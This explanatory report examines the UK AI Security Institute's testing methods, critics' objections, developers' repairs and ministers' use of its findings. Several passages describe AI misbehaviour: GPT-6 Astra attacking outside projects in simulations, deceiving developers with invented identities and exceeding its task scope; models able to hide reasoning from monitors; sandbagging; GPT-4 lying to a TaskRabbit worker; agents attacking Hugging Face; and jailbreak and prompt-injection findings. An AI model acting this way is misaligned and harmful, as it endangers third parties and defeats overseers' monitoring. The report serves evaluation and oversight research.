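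The participants also differed from the electorate. Adjusting the *Science* results to match the population's age, sex and education made little difference, but the adjustment cannot correct for everyone having chosen to do paid surveys. Hackenburg and colleagues expect the relative strength of the methods to carry over better than the exact number of points.

These findings don't show that the risk is negligible. A very small shift can decide a close election, and chatbots can hold far more conversations than a campaign could pay people to have. Repeated conversations might also keep an effect from fading, though neither study tested this. The experiments are strong evidence that models can persuade an attentive person, but nobody has yet shown how many voters would be that attentive to a chatbot.

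### Emotional support

AISI has also studied people who choose to talk to AI for company or comfort. In its Trends Report, AISI wrote that "over a third of UK citizens" had used AI for emotional support or social interaction. The figure in the detailed results is 33%, just under a third, based on a survey of 2,028 people chosen to match the UK census. The margin of error is about two percentage points, so the true figure could be slightly above or below a third.

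The 33% figure includes everyone who reported using AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year, from people who chatted with a model once out of curiosity to those who confide in one every night. Only 8% reported such use weekly and 4% daily, and these figures are a better guide to how many people might come to depend on it.

AISI looked for signs of dependence in an online forum for users of Character.AI, a service for conversations with invented characters. During one outage in June 2025, posts rose to more than 30 times the usual rate of about 33 an hour. Many people described anxiety, low mood or restlessness while the service was down. Those who posted were probably among the most attached users, so the posts are evidence that some people feel this way, but not of how common it is among the 33%.

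## How test results become headline claims, and what critics say

AISI's most quoted figures, such as the eight-month doubling time and the 40-fold increase in the effort needed to jailbreak a model, come from its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. To produce these figures from two years of tests, AISI had to choose which models and tasks to include, how to combine the scores and what to compare them with. Most criticism of the findings is about these choices, and some of the sharpest comes from AISI's own staff.

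### How AISI made the Trends Report

By December 2025, AISI had studied more than 30 systems. Its report focused on language models released between 2022 and October 2025. AISI listed more than 60 contributors but did not label the models in its charts, because it wanted to show broad trends rather than rank companies. It also warned readers not to treat the report as a forecast.

AISI usually ran each model ten times on every task. A model that succeeded in three of the ten attempts scored 0.3 for that task, and AISI averaged these scores across the tasks. A few tests used more attempts. For example, each model answered the laboratory questions with photographs 20 times.

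Ten repetitions are probably enough, because the number of tasks usually matters more. Suppose a model succeeds half the time overall. Its success rates vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, and single attempts at the same task vary around that task's rate with a standard deviation of 30 points. With *n* tasks and *r* repetitions, the standard error of the average is √((40² + 30²/*r*)/*n*). For eight tasks, that is 17.7 points with one repetition, 14.5 with ten and 14.2 with 100. Doubling the number of tasks to 16, with ten repetitions each, would reduce it to 10.3.

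AISI reported models' chemistry and biology scores relative to the experts' score, so the highest possible result depends on how well the experts did. A perfect model would score 163% higher than experts on the biology questions, where experts scored 38%, but only 56% higher on the photograph task, where experts scored 64%. A smaller lead over experts on one test therefore does not necessarily mean that models are weaker at it.

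AISI withheld the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. It described the tasks behind its main summary charts as "representative subsets" of its full collection, but outsiders cannot check whether they are.

### Why a best-so-far line never falls

Most of the report's charts have a best-so-far line, like the one for cyber tasks. The table uses invented scores for six models released in the same year to show how such a line leaves out weaker results.

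| Month of release | The model's own score | Best score so far |
|---|---|---|
| January | 30% | 30% |
| March | 20% | 30% |
| May | 45% | 45% |
| July | 25% | 45% |
| September | 40% | 45% |
| November | 50% | 50% |

The line shows the highest score so far, so it cannot fall when a new model does worse than an older one. It ends the year at 50%, although the six models average 35%. In September, someone who saw only the line would not know that the two newest models had scored 25% and 40%.

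The line can also rise by luck. If every model had a true success rate of 40% on each of 25 tasks and made ten attempts at each, chance would typically move a model's measured score by about three points. The highest score would average about 45% among ten such models and about 46% among 30, even though all were equally good. This effect is much too small to explain the rise from under 9% to 50% on apprentice-level cyber tasks.

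A line showing the best result so far is useful for judging threats, since an attacker can choose the most capable model available. It is less useful to a company that wants to know what a typical new model can do, or whether the one it has bought is any good. AISI did give each model its own row in a chart of the first three of nine stages in one early cyber range. Models had become better at the easiest of the three but still rarely completed the other two.

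### From the chart to the headline

AISI left some of the qualifications that accompany its charts out of its summary, where it wrote that "performance in some areas is doubling every eight months". The chart behind this claim shows the length of cyber tasks that models complete half the time, and AISI describes eight months as an upper bound in the text beside it. Readers could easily take "performance" to mean a success rate, which cannot keep doubling because it cannot exceed 100%.

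The summary also claims that people are increasingly entrusting AI agents with high-stakes activities such as transferring assets. To study this, AISI examined more than 1,000 public finance-related MCP servers, which are programs that let a model use outside tools. A language model, with some human checking, sorted the servers into five levels by how much they let an agent do alone. The share of new servers in the higher levels grew between December 2024 and July 2025. This is evidence of what developers were offering, but not of how many people used the servers or whether any money moved. AISI also had not checked that the servers worked as their publishers claimed.

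More errors appeared after publication. AISI had said that expert-level cyber tasks typically require more than ten years of experience, but the UK government's press release said "up to 10 years". Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* repeated the mistake, which makes the models' achievement sound smaller than it was.

### Private tests and unnamed models

Outsiders cannot rerun most of these tests because AISI keeps the questions private. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that AISI had by then published detailed results for only two named models, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It also reports that some people argued the tests could not establish whether a model was safe, because safety institutes in different countries used different ones. According to the article, OpenAI and Anthropic objected to the lack of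 common standards between the British and American institutes. The article gets the year of AISI's founding wrong, so its account of the companies' views needs confirmation.

AISI agrees that its tests cannot certify a model as safe. It says it keeps test questions secret because published ones could end up in training data or help someone plan an attack. To make testing more consistent, AISI works with other national institutes, which met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue drawing up common practices. It has also released some of its software, including Transect, a tool for following what an agent did during a test. Outsiders can use this software to repeat AISI's method on other tasks, but not to check scores on AISI's private tasks.

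This criticism is most serious where AISI's private test is the only evidence. METR found similar growth in time horizons using different tasks, and OpenAI confirmed in its system cards that AISI jailbroke its models. But nobody outside AISI has published a comparable check of the biology and chemistry question sets.

Another problem is that the report does not name the companies. AISI found that some companies' safeguards were much weaker than others', but customers cannot tell from the report which companies to avoid, and the companies with weaker safeguards face no public pressure to improve them. AISI's explanation is that the report was not meant to compare developers.

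In 2026 AISI published results for named models, though mostly about hacking. FAR.AI published the public comparison of named developers' safeguards that July. When AISI doesn't name a model, nobody can check AISI's score against other results for the same model, though the overall trends can still be right.

### Expert scores and automated marking

AISI's claim that models outperform "PhD-level experts" depends on who counted as an expert. AISI accepted professional experience in place of a doctorate, such as four or more years in biosecurity policy. Someone with that background may know a great deal about dangerous pathogens without having worked in a laboratory recently. In the Trends Report, AISI does not give the number of experts behind the 38% and 48% baselines, and its error bars show the uncertainty in the models' scores but not in the experts'.

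A different panel of experts could easily have changed the size of the models' lead. But the biology experts scored 38% and would have needed about 61% to match the best model. The claim that the best models beat the experts on these questions is therefore much better supported than the claim that they did so "by up to 60%".

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) acknowledges several of these difficulties. Evaluators have to decide whether human participants may use the internet, how much time they get, how to motivate them and how to check that they are paying attention. Each choice can raise or lower the human score, and AISI presented them as open design questions.

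Automated marking raises similar doubts, because a language model used as a marker may favour answers that resemble its own. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) recommends checking the accuracy and bias of any model used to extract or interpret answers. AISI compares its automated markers with human experts, and in 2025 it published a statistical framework for assessing how reliable automated markers are.

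Marking errors can raise or lower a measured score. If a share *p* of the answers are correct, and the marker rejects a share *m* of the correct ones and accepts a share *f* of the wrong ones, the measured score is *p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*. If half the answers are correct, a strict marker that rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 1% of wrong ones would give a score of 45.5%. A lenient marker that rejects no correct answers but accepts 30% of wrong ones would give 65%.

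If these error rates stay the same, the measured score still rises when models improve. The trend becomes misleading if newer models write more convincing wrong answers and the marker accepts more of them. This is a concern for long laboratory protocols, where human experts often found the automated marks too generous. The problem does not affect capture-the-flag scores, which do not depend on a model's judgement.

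### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. For example, GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning, but a model that had memorised the answers could score highly without being able to reason.

Bean and colleagues, including an AISI researcher, reviewed 445 language-model tests presented at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Almost every paper had a weakness in how it defined the ability being tested, chose the tasks, scored them or interpreted the results. About 78% of the papers defined what they wanted to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were disputed. Around 27% relied at least partly on questions that happened to be available. Such questions can be unrepresentative. For example, examiners setting a mathematics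 exam without calculators choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy.

The review did not cover AISI's private tests, but it offers a useful standard for comparison.

| Practice | Share of the 445 tests | AISI's Trends Report |
|---|---|---|
| Uses error estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% | Error bars on the charts where applicable |
| Compares models with people | 32.4% | Expert scores in chemistry and biology |
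| Compares the test with a more realistic setting | 31.2% | Laboratory checks of selected protocols |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | Less than 10% | Mostly questions, exercises and simulations |

AISI therefore did better than most conference papers at statistics and human comparisons, but it too had few complete real-world tasks. The percentages are approximate because the reviewers often had to use their judgement. When two of them assessed the same paper, they agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale similar to Cohen's kappa).

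Bean and colleagues also warn that a test can accidentally measure skills it wasn't meant to. A weak model may know the answer but fail because it misunderstands complicated instructions or uses the wrong format. Some of the improvement in AISI's charts since 2022 could therefore come from models getting better at following instructions, rather than from greater knowledge of biology or hacking. Following instructions better would still make the models more useful to an attacker.

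AISI responds by starting from a *risk model*, a description of the steps by which a model could contribute to harm, and designing tests for those steps. In 2024, it reported that models' abilities varied greatly between areas of cyber security, so a poor score in one area did not rule out danger in another. It also wanted to use prompts from real novices when testing how much a model would help novices. The approach is sensible, but outsiders can judge how well AISI has followed it only where AISI publishes both the risk model and the tasks.

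### Lessons from research on apes

Twelve AISI researchers made a related criticism of studies of AI *scheming*, in which a model secretly and strategically pursues goals that its developers did not intend. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compared these studies with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach human language to apes. At least seven of the twelve researchers also contributed to the Trends Report.

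A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and once signed "water bird" when she saw a swan, which her trainers took as evidence of real language. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the researchers had been prompting him without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs that repeatedly asked for an orange.

Summerfield and colleagues thought scheming research was repeating some of these mistakes. It relied too much on striking anecdotes, often lacked control conditions and a clear theory, and described models as if they had human intentions. They also pointed out that a small, closely connected group wrote most of the papers, which made groupthink more likely.

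In one of their examples, from OpenAI's tests of GPT-4, the model lied to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do small jobs, to get help with a test meant to block software. Many people later cited this as an AI deceiving a human by its own choice. But a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model, and OpenAI never published the full transcript.

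They suggested testing whether an alarming result depends on an alarming scenario. If a model sometimes disobeys an order to shut down because it was also ordered to finish its work, researchers could give it equally contradictory instructions about which dessert to recommend. If its responses are just as inconsistent, the original result probably shows confusion about instructions more than a desire to survive.

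Summerfield and colleagues don't deny that models could scheme, and they call for better methods because they take the risk seriously. Their paper appeared before AISI's own incident of July 2026, but its standards are useful for judging how AISI handled it. The transcript of one agent attacking a software project was an anecdote, though a serious one because the targets were real people. AISI later replayed the run under different conditions and counted the results, which is much closer to what Summerfield and colleagues had asked for. The phrase "motivated reasoning" in AISI's study still describes the model in human terms, and is harder to justify than the counts of what the model did.

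### From the test to the world

AISI accepts that success in a test may not lead to success elsewhere. In 2024, the AI Security Institute wrote that automated tests do not mirror real use and that nobody should draw strong conclusions from them alone. It planned to use them as the first of three stages:

- *Light* tests are automated and take a few days, or up to two weeks with checking and reporting. They give early warning but only low confidence.
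- *Standard* tests follow if the first results suggest a worrying increase in ability. Over one or two weeks, staff adapt the tests to the model, study individual successes and failures, and do some expert red-teaming.
- *Elevated* tests are for large jumps in ability or other serious concerns. They can include studies of how much the model helps people, and may take several weeks.

AISI did not yet know how reliably the quick tests predicted the results of the slower ones. This matters because several of the Trends Report's headlines, including the 60% lead over biology experts, come from automated tests. AISI supported some of these headlines with other evidence, such as laboratory checks, but it published too little about its laboratory studies for readers to tell how well the test scores predicted people's success.

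A score also does not show how much danger is too much. In 2024 AISI was working on *capability thresholds*, levels of ability that would call for specific precautions, and planned to decide in advance which test results would cross them. The Trends Report gives no such thresholds. It reports that models completed half of the apprentice-level cyber tasks, but not whether AISI considers 50% dangerous.

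### Selection and dependence on companies

AISI decides which results the public sees. The Trends Report includes the three stages of the cyber range, 11 of the 20 self-replication tests and three protocol tasks. According to Mint's *AI oversight*, a September 2026 opinion column, strict non-disclosure agreements also prevent staff from speaking openly, though they discuss their concerns about new systems privately.

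The choice of which results to publish could make AI look more or less capable. AISI published some results that made models look weak, such as their failures to finish a plasmid design, so there is no clear sign that it chose only alarming ones. It said it would publish regular editions of the report, which would make selective reporting easier to spot if each edition used the same measures. AISI had listed no second edition by late October 2026.

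Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI has been highly effective but depends too much on companies' goodwill. An institute that needs access to a company's next model has a reason to avoid embarrassing that company, even if nobody asks it to. Political decisions can also cut off access. According to The Indian Express, AISI said in September 2026 that Anthropic was letting only organisations in the United States use Mythos 5.1, one of its newest models. If AISI cannot test the most capable model, its best-so-far line will be too low, and the public may not know by how much.

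Mint takes a more favourable view of AISI's independence. It argues that AISI has no commercial conflict of interest and that its base in London keeps it at a distance from Silicon Valley's money and ideology. AISI also has much more public funding than its American counterpart, about £66 million a year compared with $10 million. But its staff include people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and from AI safety organisations, so it is not entirely separate from either group.

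AISI's publications in 2026 suggest that its dependence on early access has not stopped it from publishing unfavourable results. It reported that GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its task in simulations, and it also reported jailbreaking several OpenAI models. But outsiders cannot compare the results AISI chose to publish with the ones it kept private. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should rely less on early access by helping British testing companies to develop and by doing more research on how to verify AI systems and trace what agents do. This would make AISI more useful when it cannot get early access, but it would not replace tests of the newest models.

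### Why the tests may understate what models can do

The opposite criticism is that AISI's results understate what models can do. AISI accepts this possibility in the Trends Report, and it later found that raising the token limit made models' cyber time horizons several times as long.

A company may also give the AI Security Institute (AISI) only a short time to test a model before release, while users will have months to find better prompts and tools. In 2024 AISI wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to find the most that a skilled and determined person could get from a model. It suggested retesting a model after release whenever the developer adds important tools or lets customers train it further, or when outsiders find a better way to use it.

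Spending more effort on one model than another also makes comparisons less fair. If AISI spends two weeks improving the tools for model A and uses a standard set for model B, any lead A has may come partly from the extra work. Giving both models the same standard tools would make the comparison fairer but could underestimate what both can do.

Extra effort can also make a score too high. If staff adjust a scaffold until it does well on certain tasks and then test it on the same ones, they may have fitted it to those tasks without making the model better at others. AISI tries to avoid this by using separate tasks for development and testing, but the Trends Report is unclear about whether it did so for one important result, a gain of nearly ten percentage points from a better cyber scaffold. According to the text, AISI measured the gain on the development tasks, whereas the chart caption suggests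 that it developed the scaffold on separate ones. If AISI used the same tasks for both, the gain is probably an overestimate.

A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. AISI confirmed that models can do this when instructed to, including open-weight models several generations old, but that doesn't show whether they do it without being told. Summerfield and colleagues objected to drawing alarming conclusions from such experiments, because a model that underperforms when told to is only following instructions.

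AISI used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of earlier tests for models deliberately underperforming without being prompted to. The monitor found no transcript in which a model wrote that it intended to underperform, though a few models noticed that they were being tested and acted differently. If the monitor missed no cases and the transcripts were independent and typical, the true rate would probably be below about 0.11% (3 divided by 2,700). If it caught only half the cases, the limit would be about 0.22%.

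The monitor reads only a model's text, so it would miss sandbagging that left no trace there. AISI also tried *deception probes*, small programs that check a model's internal activity for signs of sandbagging. These worked well on small models, but both the probes and the monitor were less accurate on a larger model doing a more complicated task with tools, partly because deliberate failures are hard to distinguish from honest mistakes. Sandbagging is therefore a possible source of error, but AISI has looked for it and not found it, whereas low token limits and weak scaffolds have measurably reduced scores.

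AISI's wrong forecast for Zero Energy also suggests that underestimating models' abilities is a real problem, at least for cyber skills.

Both criticisms can be true of the same test. A model may be capable of more than its score suggests, even if the task it completed is easier than a real attack or experiment. Giving the model more tokens would correct the first problem but not the second.

### Which headline claims survive

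Claims that something happened at least once are the hardest to undermine. If a model completed an expert-level cyber task without cheating, using a different expert panel or averaging the results differently would not change that. Claims about how much better or faster models have become depend more on AISI's choices. Claims about what people could do with the models need evidence from outside the tests.

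| Headline claim | Main weaknesses | What still stands |
|---|---|---|
| AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested | The tests are private and most early models are unnamed | The claim itself, which developers' reports support for several later models |
| The best models went from under 9% to 50% on apprentice-level cyber tasks | The line shows only the best models, on exercises without defenders | A large improvement that chance cannot explain |
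| The length of cyber tasks that models complete doubles every eight months | Estimated human times and a tight token limit | Rapid growth, probably faster than the headline figure |
| Models beat biology experts by up to 60% | An uncertain expert baseline and automated marking | The best models beat AISI's experts on written questions |
| Non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virus protocol | AISI did not publish the success rates, and a written plan is not laboratory work | AI helps non-experts with planning |
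| Jailbreaking a newer model took 40 times as much effort | One pair of unnamed models and one subject | Some safeguards now hold for hours against experts |
| Scores on self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% | Simplified tasks, and only 11 of the 20 tests | Models improved at separate steps, but AISI did not test the whole process |

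## What AI developers did with the findings

AISI cannot order a company to change or withhold a model, so its findings affect a product only if the developer acts on them. A developer may receive a finding privately, and can quote it in a system card, repair the weakness, or change its release plans. OpenAI and Anthropic say they have quoted AISI's results and repaired weaknesses that its testers found. Neither their accounts of this work nor AISI's describe a finding that delayed or limited a release.

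### Results sent privately

In May 2024, AISI wrote that it had given each developer detailed findings on its own model, so that the company could assess and improve the model's safety.

AISI is the only source for the claim that the companies received its results. The claim is probably true, because the companies could easily have contradicted it, but it does not show what they did with the results. The developer of the anonymous Green model, for example, might have trained it to refuse more harmful requests, or might have done nothing. Outsiders cannot check, because they do not know which model Green was.

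### Repairs in 2025

The evidence for repairs is better because the companies have described them. On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI.

According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), AISI began testing the company's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. The work continued through the July release of ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, and the August release of GPT-5. The two teams met about once a week. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked it again.

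AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities and described them to OpenAI in detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing its products, to some by correcting how it enforced its policies, and to others by further training its *classifiers*, the programs that judge whether content is harmful. It also fixed faulty settings that had let harmful content through unchecked, and used AISI's universal jailbreaks to measure and improve its monitoring.

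Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) is about Constitutional Classifiers, the company's system for detecting and blocking jailbreaks. AISI and CAISI tested several versions of it on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and found weaknesses before and after release. The table lists Anthropic's examples.

| Kind of weakness | What Anthropic reported doing |
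|---|---|
| Prompt injection, in which hidden instructions mislead an AI system | Patched the weaknesses |
| A universal jailbreak that escaped detection | Restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack |
| Requests in code or cipher | Improved its detection systems |
| Universal jailbreaks that disguised harmful content | Made targeted improvements to its filters |
| A universal jailbreak that an automated system had developed | Was still using it to improve the safeguards |

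The second repair was the most extensive because Anthropic changed the design of its safeguards instead of blocking one attack. Anthropic did not claim to have finished a repair for the last example.

### Who found the weaknesses, and whether the repairs worked

Anthropic did not say which of the two institutes found which weakness, so its examples do not show how much AISI contributed. OpenAI did, and credited CAISI, not AISI, with finding two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI fixed within one business day. NIST, the American standards agency that includes CAISI, attributed the improvements at both companies to CAISI's research, carried out in partnership with AISI. OpenAI's biological safeguards are therefore the clearest case of repairs that followed AISI's own findings.

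Beaumont later said AISI's biosecurity tests with the two companies had found "dozens of vulnerabilities" in total. This is consistent with OpenAI's figure of more than a dozen, but it does not show how serious the vulnerabilities were or how many the companies fixed.

There is weaker evidence that the repairs worked than that the companies made them. Neither company published how often AISI's attacks succeeded before and after the changes. OpenAI reported that AISI thought the full system had become substantially stronger. By the end, a universal attack on it required sophisticated techniques, and developing one set off many warnings. OpenAI had turned off account bans so that AISI could continue, but an ordinary attacker would probably have lost the account.

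In a short post, *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, AISI confirmed that both companies had given it detailed access, including to non-public tools and information, and directed readers to the companies' accounts. AISI would presumably have objected if OpenAI had misreported its opinion, but the post does not assess the repaired safeguards.

In December 2025 AISI reported that jailbreaking one model had taken 40 times as much effort as jailbreaking an older one. Successful repairs would produce this kind of improvement, but AISI named neither model, so outsiders cannot connect the result to any repair described in September.

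It is also hard to know what the companies would have found without AISI. OpenAI's biological safeguards went through more than 5,000 hours of other testing, some of it by outside partners. In a later account of preparing GPT-6 Astra for release, OpenAI wrote that it had improved GPT-5.6's protection against universal jailbreaks found through its own automated attacks. Others might have found some of the same problems as AISI, though perhaps only after release.

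### Repairs in 2026

OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 also report that the company changed the safeguards after AISI jailbroke the models. AISI did not confirm in either case that the final safeguards would be effective.

These cases are more informative than the accounts from 2025 because they include AISI's doubts about the result. They are good evidence both that OpenAI acted on AISI's findings and that fixing a particular jailbreak does not make a model secure. They also suggest that OpenAI did not require AISI's approval before a release, since it released both models without it.

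### Where AISI appears in system cards

AISI's results appear in different parts of the cards, depending on what it tested. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 has a section on AISI's tests in its *alignment assessment*, which examines whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Sections on tests by two other outside organisations, Apollo Research and Andon Labs, come directly after that section. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI described AISI's attacks under cyber safeguards, separately from its other outside red-teaming.

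Anthropic also used AISI's results as evidence of what its models could do. In the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported AISI's cyber range tests alongside five other cyber evaluations. It concluded that Opus 5 was better at cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 but not as good as Mythos 5.

A system card that reports a finding is strong evidence that the developer knew of it and was willing to publish it. But the developer writes the card, and outsiders cannot see what else AISI told the company.

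### What OpenAI published about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026, has two sections on AISI's tests, one on the model's behaviour and one on how easy the model is to monitor.

The behaviour tests included simulations of difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated the results of every action. In some runs, Astra attacked imaginary open-source projects unrelated to its task. It wrote malicious code, invented identities to deceive developers, and made honest contributions first to gain trust.

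AISI also tested Astra's ability to do mathematics without writing down its reasoning. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning has nothing to check if the model can solve the problem without writing any. Another test measured how well a model could follow instructions about the form of its written reasoning. A model that can control that form might also be able to hide things from a monitor.

| AISI's test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
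|---|---|---|
| Attacks on outside targets, when the instructions did not mention internet access | 60 of 499 runs (12%) | No figure in the card |
| Attacks on outside targets, when the instructions more clearly ruled out internet access | 2 of 500 runs (0.4%) | No figure in the card |
| Length of mathematics problem solved half the time without written reasoning | 30.9 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Success at following instructions about its written reasoning | 93% | 48% |

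A clearer instruction reduced the attacks by a factor of 30, which is useful to anyone who gives such a model a task. However, two attacks in 500 runs would still be too many for a company that runs thousands of agents.

In a set of runs chosen because they were more likely to produce attacks, Astra always considered the task's scope in its reasoning, and often went beyond it anyway. It asked the user for permission in 81% of cases, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages.

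OpenAI also included a favourable result. AISI found no case in which Astra sabotaged AI safety research without being prompted to, and the model very rarely refused to help with such research.

The card also includes AISI's reservations. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and AISI did not know how much this affected Astra's behaviour. AISI had limited time for the monitoring tests and could not run any in which Astra worked as an agent. It found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but made no claim about whether Astra would succeed. The mathematics figure might also be too high if some of the problems were in Astra's training data.

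### What OpenAI left out

The main gap in the card is that its section on AISI's simulated attacks gives figures only for Astra, not for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's summary at the front of the card describes Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on the company's own tests. AISI published a comparison on 28 September, in which Astra attacked outside targets more than four times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol.

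AISI may not have finished the comparison when OpenAI published the card, so its absence is not evidence that OpenAI hid it. The later report also gave Astra a higher rate than the card's 12%, probably because the figures come from different sets of simulations. Still, someone who read only the card would not know that Astra had done worse than its predecessor on one of AISI's tests.

The results are also easy to miss, because a reader has to open the full card to find them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a shorter page published on the same day, describes the improvement in alignment and the decline in monitorability but does not mention AISI or its simulated attacks.

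In its section on AISI's monitoring tests, OpenAI also reported AISI's finding that the service did not always supply summaries of Astra's reasoning. Up to 80% were missing in some long cyber runs. AISI warned that this could weaken any monitoring that relied on the summaries, including its own. OpenAI did not say in that section whether it had fixed the problem.

### Whether a finding changed a risk rating

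Developers use risk ratings to decide which precautions a model needs. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cyber security, "High" for biology and chemistry, and below "High" for AI self-improvement. The AISI results described above did not fit any of these three categories. They concern how Astra behaves and how easily people can monitor it, and OpenAI gave no rating for either.

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cyber security if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity level in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal. Neither condition refers to a score on an AISI test.

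OpenAI based its cyber rating on public and internal benchmarks, work by its own experts and outside tests by Irregular. In one of the expert tests, Astra took 29 hours to break into a web browser that lacked some of its normal protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. In another, it found a way to gain higher privileges on a protected operating system within 12 hours. Irregular reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

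AISI reported Astra's success on the Zero Energy range on 1 December, about three months after OpenAI announced the Critical rating. The result is consistent with the rating but came too late to influence it. AISI might have shared earlier results privately, but OpenAI did not cite any such results as a reason for the rating.

Anthropic's card for Opus 5 comes closer to showing that AISI influenced a risk assessment, because it includes AISI's range tests in the evidence on the model's cyber skills. The other five evaluations might have led to the same conclusion by themselves. To show that AISI's result changed the conclusion, Anthropic would have to explain what it had concluded before seeing that result.

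### Whether a finding changed a release

None of the September 2025 accounts describes a release that a company delayed, limited or cancelled because of AISI's findings. OpenAI described the biosecurity work as ongoing and not tied to any particular launch, and it released ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 while that work continued.

OpenAI explained part of its decision to release GPT-6 Astra. Its own tests and AISI's both showed that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and could do much more without written reasoning. OpenAI published this finding and called the decline in monitorability substantial. But its own tests also showed that Astra was more likely than Sol to respect security and safety restrictions. OpenAI said this made it "confident in still deploying this model to the wider public".

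OpenAI said it had no current plans to offer a setting in which Astra would answer without reasoning first, and it referred to AISI's mathematics result in the same passage. This is perhaps the closest the card comes to linking a restriction to an AISI finding. But it is weak evidence that AISI's result led to the restriction, because OpenAI did not give that result as its reason and its own tests had found the same ability.

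OpenAI also extended its monitoring for harmful behaviour to all public use of Astra with tools. This could help stop attacks like those in AISI's simulations, but OpenAI attributed the change to its experience of using Astra internally. It had tightened its internal controls after its agents attacked the AI model host Hugging Face in July 2026.

Anthropic's release of one model in two forms shows why a restriction alone is not evidence of AISI's influence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as versions of the same model with different levels of safeguards. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards against certain tasks in fields such as biology and cyber security. AISI had no access to Mythos 5.1 in September, so an AISI test of that model is very unlikely to have prompted the split, though AISI's work on earlier Mythos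 models might have influenced Anthropic.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI found GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview similarly skilled at cyber-attacks. AISI has not published a skill level above which a developer should hold a model back, so OpenAI and Anthropic could reach different decisions without either ignoring its findings.

AISI may have affected a release even though no case is documented. A company that postponed a launch for a week after a bad result would not have to tell anyone, and AISI's staff reportedly work under strict non-disclosure agreements. But AISI and the developers have been keen to publicise repairs as proof that their cooperation works. A postponed launch would be better proof, so their silence is some evidence that AISI's findings have not delayed one.

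Fixing a problem before release also changes what customers receive, even if the company releases the product on schedule. By that looser standard, AISI has influenced several products.

### The interruption in autumn 2026

AISI needs access to a model to give its developer findings before release. According to The Indian Express, news reports in September 2026 said that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. Infosecurity Magazine put it more strongly, writing that the Trump administration had blocked access for testing bodies outside the United States. British ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to any model other than Mythos 5.1.

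On 12 October, AI minister Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name all the models, so it was unclear from the announcement whether AISI could now test Mythos 5.1.

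## How ministers and Parliament cited the findings

Ministers have used AISI's findings mainly to defend a system in which companies voluntarily submit their models for testing. People who want a law have used the same work. In 2026, ministers often pointed to the institute itself, or to its early access to models, without mentioning any of its findings.

### Before the Seoul summit

AISI published its first technical results in May 2024, in the week of the Seoul AI summit, which Rishi Sunak's Conservative government co-hosted with South Korea. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, presented them in its fourth progress report. He wrote that models could supply knowledge with both good and harmful uses, that they struggled in some areas, and that even basic jailbreaks got past their safeguards.

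Hogarth's summary was fair because he made clear that the results came from one exercise on publicly available models, and he mentioned the models' failures as well as their successes.

In the same report he set out the government's AI strategy, including its view that "premature or excessively broad regulation can damage innovation". Britain had not legislated, and AISI's job was to measure the risks so that policymakers understood them. The results were therefore part of a case for measuring the risks before deciding about laws.

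A government could have cited the easily broken safeguards as a reason to set a minimum standard rather than wait, but one round of tests on five unnamed models was a weak basis for a law. A standard written around the simple attacks of spring 2024 would also have gone out of date quickly, because by late 2025 some safeguards withstood attacks for hours.

Hogarth argued that the tests were limited because many risks depend on how people deploy a model, so the government also had to ask whether society could withstand those risks. Michelle Donelan, the science secretary, was about to announce an AISI programme on this in Seoul.

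### The change of name

By February 2025 Labour was in office, and Peter Kyle presented the institute's new name as reflecting its focus. The title of the government's announcement linked the change to economic growth. Both reasons concerned priorities and did not depend on any test result.

The renamed institute would, however, no longer focus on bias, the subject of its earlier test on career advice.

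### The government's account of the Trends Report

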